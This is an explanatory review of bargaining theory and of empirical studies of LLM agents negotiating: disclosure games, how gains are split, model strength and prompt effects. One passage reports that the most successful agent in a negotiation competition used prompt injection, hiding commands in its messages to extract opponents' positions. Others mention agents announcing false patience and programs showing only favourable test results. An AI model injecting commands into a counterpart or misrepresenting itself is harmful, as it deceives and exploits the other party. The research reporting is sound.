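Lying causes the problem in the slot example, so letting the parties prove their claims might remove it. Economists have long known that people who can prove what they know may end up revealing information they would rather hide. If sellers can prove the quality of their goods, the best seller does so. The next best then gains by doing the same, to distinguish itself from the rest, and this continues until buyers assume the worst about any seller who stays silent.

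Unravelling fails when evidence exposes something a partner can exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example in which country 1 offers country 2 a share of some territory, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that it is. Country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 to a strong country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. Country 1 does best to offer 0.2, which a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one refuses, leading to war. This offer gives country 1 an average payoff of 0.68.

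If country 2 is strong, it could prove this by letting inspectors in, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point, and country 1 would attack that site. Country 1 would also have no reason to offer more than 0.6, which is what war is worth to country 2 anyway. Country 2 therefore refuses inspection, and the two countries fight.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses a related problem, in which a party that learns the other's secret uses it to leave the other with the least it would accept. A party that can disclose evidence can then be worse off, at least in some equilibria, than if it had none to show.

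DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution makes disclosure conditional on the other party's code. Each program reveals its type only to programs committed to revealing theirs and to playing their part in an agreed plan, which in the example includes leaving the weak point alone. If one program departs from this, the others punish it without revealing anything to it. This gives another folk theorem, in which every feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if each type expects at least as much as it could get while the others punish it.

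Earlier results of this kind covered only incentive-compatible outcomes, because a party could lie about its type. Verified disclosure removes that restriction. A and B could prove c and v to each other and trade at the midpoint whenever v exceeds c, which would recover the full 1/6.

In the simplest version, programs cooperate only with programs that match exactly. DiGiovanni and Clifton also adapt Oesterheld's simulation method, so that each program checks whether the others disclose their private information and cooperate. The programs share a source of random numbers, so when one copy cooperates without a full check, they all do. If the chance of this is 1 percent, no player can gain more than about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game by deviating.

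DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither current AI systems nor human institutions meet these demanding assumptions. A program has to show that the code it reveals is the code it runs. The other program might also read the private data directly from that code before revealing anything in return. One remedy is to keep the code for strategy separate from the private data. Another is to place copies of both programs in a sealed environment, where they inspect each other and report only what their commitments allow. The environment deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything else, so the parties have to trust the environment instead of each other's program.

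Separately developed systems may also be unable to check each other's commitments, especially when these are implicit in the weights of a neural network. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly argues that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical and lead to incompatible implementations.

Even genuine evidence can mislead if a party chooses which evidence to show. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) considers a sender that publicly commits to one test but can privately run more and reveal only the results it likes. If the receiver is sufficiently uncertain how many extra tests the sender can run, and the sender could gain by choosing among the results, the sender can no longer get the payoff an honest commitment would have given it. The theory isn't about AI, but a program that can easily test many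 copies of itself and show only the best result would face the same suspicion. Conditional disclosure avoids this problem only if a program reveals its whole type, or at least everything its partner needs to know.

If all of this worked, the two countries would avoid war, but they would still have to choose among the terms the folk theorem allows. For example, they could share equally what a war would have destroyed, giving country 2 a share of 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Country 1 would then average 0.62, less than the 0.68 it expects when country 2 keeps its strength secret. Or country 2 could get 0.65 if strong and 0.2 if weak, which would give country 1 an average of 0.71.

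## How do today's AI agents divide gains when they bargain?

Agents built on large language models usually reach a deal when they bargain, but they don't follow any single rule for dividing the gains. The split depends on which model plays which role, who makes the offers and how the instructions are worded. In some experiments the agents divide the gains almost equally, and in others one side takes nearly everything.

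### One final offer

The single take-it-or-leave-it offer described earlier is called the ultimatum game. Affonso (2026) reports in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* that people offer about 40 percent on average, far more than a purely self-interested proposer would.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol play a business version of this game. A seller has a unit that is worth $10,000 to one buyer and nothing to anyone else. Before they settle the price, the seller can spend $8,000 adapting the unit, which raises its value to the buyer to $22,000. The buyer then names a price, and the seller accepts or refuses. Both agents knew all these numbers and had instructions to maximize their owners'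 profit. (In half the games, every amount was three times as large.)

In the 864 games where buyers could name their own price, all but two offers were $0 or $1,000. The sellers always accepted and never adapted the unit. Since neither side gets anything without a sale, Nash's rule would have set the price of the unadapted unit at $5,000. In a separate experiment without the instruction to maximize profit, sellers still never adapted the unit under these terms, and nearly all offers were $0 or $1,000.

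Splitting the unit's value equally at that stage wouldn't have made the investment worthwhile either. A seller that adapted the unit would get $11,000 for it and keep $3,000 after costs, less than the $5,000 it could get without adapting. The parties have to settle the terms before the seller spends the money. In another version of the game, the buyer had an option to buy at $15,000 and couldn't propose any other price. All 288 sellers adapted the unit, and with the smaller amounts each side gained $7,000. This is also Nash's division of the largest possible gain, but it resulted from the price the researchers wrote into the contract.

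When the buyer could drop the option and name its own price, no seller adapted. In an earlier experiment with people, such an option raised the share of pairs in which the seller invested from 41.5 to 67.2 percent.

In more abstract games, some models were much more generous. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 standard games and found that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent in ultimatum games, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. In the game where both players make secret demands, Anthropic's models asked for only 32 to 41 percent. If each player gets what it asked for, two such agents leave at least 18 percent unclaimed.

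Claude models offered about half in one study and next to nothing in the other. Yao and colleagues used a newer model, and their game resembled a business deal rather than a textbook exercise, but we can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered. Models may repeat answers from their training data when they are given a well-known game. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models refused more ultimatum offers under conditions meant to induce sadness or disgust, as people do. It suggests that this may reflect how well the training data cover such experiments.

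### Offers and counteroffers

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. For up to ten rounds, a buyer and a seller took turns proposing an order size and a payment. Both knew the seller's cost, the retail price and each other's discount factors, but only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. Of these 2,160 negotiations, 98.9 percent ended in a deal, and buyers got 53.5 percent of the gains on average.

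In theory, the split in this game depends heavily on the two sides' discount factors, which measure patience. When the seller's was 0.9 and the buyer's was 0.4, the theoretical benchmark gave the buyer about 13 percent, but the agents gave it 40 percent. When the discount factors were swapped, the benchmark gave the buyer 91 percent and the agents gave it 71 percent. The more patient side did better, as Rubinstein's theory predicts, but by a much smaller margin. The agents' results fell between Rubinstein's prediction and that of Nash's rule, which ignores impatience and gives each side half here.

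Buyers' average share also differed by company, at 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50 percent with Google's Gemini models and 40 percent with OpenAI's models. The 40 percent figure doesn't necessarily show a bias toward sellers, because sellers were more patient in two of the four patience settings and less patient in only one. If we ignore the private information about demand, Rubinstein's formula gives buyers an average of about 43 percent across the four settings.

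Liang and Xu also paired the three companies' strongest models with each other. These models reached a deal in all 1,440 mixed negotiations, whereas the learning agents trained on different norms often failed to coordinate. The table shows the buyer's share of the gains, in percent.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 54.3 | 59.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |
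| Qwen3-Max | 66.4 | 79.0 | 91.4 |

Qwen3-Max is the most successful buyer against every seller, and it keeps the least as a seller against every buyer. Both contribute to the buyer's 91.4 percent when Qwen3-Max bargains with itself. Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in mixed pairings, but this partly reflects its opponents. Gemini-3-Pro's average as a buyer includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the seller that keeps the least, while Qwen3-Max's average doesn't, because mixed pairings exclude bargaining with itself.

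Even when a split is nearly equal, the agents may not have been aiming for equality. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) had models haggle over an item worth 20 to 40 units to the seller and 60 to 80 to the buyer, with each side knowing only its own value. Sellers often opened at 50 whatever the item was worth to them, and the final price stayed close to the opening one. The two prices had a correlation of 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, each playing against itself. A price of 50 splits the gains equally if the values are 40 and 60, but gives the seller three quarters if they are 20 and 60.

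### When one agent is stronger

Among models from the same company, the stronger one usually gets a larger share of the gains. In 480 of Liang and Xu's negotiations, GPT-5.2 faced the smaller GPT-5-mini, and all 480 ended in a deal. GPT-5.2 got 64.8 percent of the gains as the seller and 52.3 percent as the buyer. It did better as a seller partly because it held out longer.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage in negotiations over cars, electronics and houses. Nine models played both buyer and seller in every pairing, across 50 products and five budget levels, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. Some models closed many deals at thin margins, while others held out for better prices and closed fewer.

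To measure the effect of unequal ability, Zhu and colleagues compared prices in 39 cases where every pairing of models they examined reached a deal. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, was both buyer and seller, the price was 6 percent below retail. Three weaker models got only 3 to 5 percent off when they bought from DeepSeek-R1, but gave 11 to 17 percent off when they sold to it. Having a weak agent therefore cost sellers more than it cost buyers.

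Most tests of agent markets use invented goods or customers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation, agents trade on behalf of synthetic consumers and businesses. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) instead used employees' own belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and their agents then negotiated without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but employees exchanged goods only on the terms agreed in one of them. In that version, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items.

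In two of the versions, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all 782 deals in the four versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so switching which side had the stronger agent would move the price by about $5, or roughly 25%. These differences may overstate Opus's skill at bargaining, because Opus agents may also have found better opportunities. Prices alone don't show how the two sides split the gains, since that depends on the most the buyer would have paid.

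Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If people can't tell when an agent gets them a worse price, asking them whether a deal was fair won't reveal the disadvantage.

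### How much instructions matter

An agent's owner can also influence the split by writing better instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then met in about 120,000 negotiations. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. They all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the prompts.

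Agents with friendlier prompts reached more deals but got less from them. Agents with more assertive prompts got more from the deals they reached. The agent with the best overall results was prompted to prepare at length before negotiating. It reached agreement in 81 percent of its negotiations, among the highest rates in the competition. This is well below the 98.9 percent in Liang and Xu's main experiment, perhaps because the competition's organizers explicitly told the agents that they could walk away.

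The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in its messages to make the other agent reveal its bargaining position. Unlike the mutual code-reading discussed earlier, this gave the two agents no way to hold each other to a deal. The agent's opponents rated negotiating with it among the worst experiences in the competition.

In Anthropic's market, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its chance of selling or on the prices it got, after controlling for higher asking prices. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because competitors wrote and tested whole strategies while the employees gave brief preferences in an interview. A small effect could also easily go undetected in a market of 69 people.

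Instructions can also change the result in ways their author didn't intend. Zhu and colleagues told buyers to get the lowest price they could, but buyers with bigger budgets got smaller discounts. Discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the best and worst budget levels. Some buyers revealed their budgets when asked, and the seller then raised its price toward that figure, sometimes above the retail price.

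Patience is another setting that an owner can choose. Liang and Xu distinguish the discount factor in an agent's prompt from the owner's actual loss from delay. Since the agents gave more to the side with the higher discount factor in its prompt, an owner can gain by having its agent announce more patience than the owner has. This is much like a program rewriting its own utility function, but the owner only has to edit one line of the prompt. All the factors in Liang and Xu's analysis together explained only 15 percent of the variation in buyers' shares, and patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained portion. Most of the differences between deals therefore had other causes.

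### How far the theory applies

In most of these experiments, the researchers assigned payoffs in money and assumed that each agent wanted the highest average payoff. But a language model has no stated utility function, and its choices may not be consistent enough to define one. An agent trained to be agreeable may accept a poor price to close the deal, and the assigned payoffs don't include that preference. Paying the agents in lottery tickets, as Roth and Malouf did with people, wouldn't solve this problem.

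Some agents even accepted less than they would have got without a deal, which bargaining theory assumes nobody will do. Liang and Xu told their agents to reject contracts that would lose money, but in negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted such a contract 19.2 percent of the time. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle group and zero for the strongest models.

Nash's solution isn't defined in Zhu and colleagues' experiment because a buyer's budget is the most the buyer may spend, not necessarily what the product is worth to it. If the budget for a car rises from $10,000 to $12,000, a calculation based on budgets would add $2,000 to the buyer's gain, although the car is no more useful than before.

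*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents based on GPT-4o could earn as much as people did when bargaining. But people tended to look for fair exchanges, while the agents made concessions to get their offers accepted. An agent that concedes this readily might do well against cooperative partners but badly against one that expects it to concede.

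A model's behavior can also change from one version to the next. In Affonso's tests of the prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperative choices fell from 50.3 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano. It rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent over four of Google's models. These figures measure cooperation, not how models divide gains, but they are a reason to test how a new version bargains even if the previous one divided gains equally.
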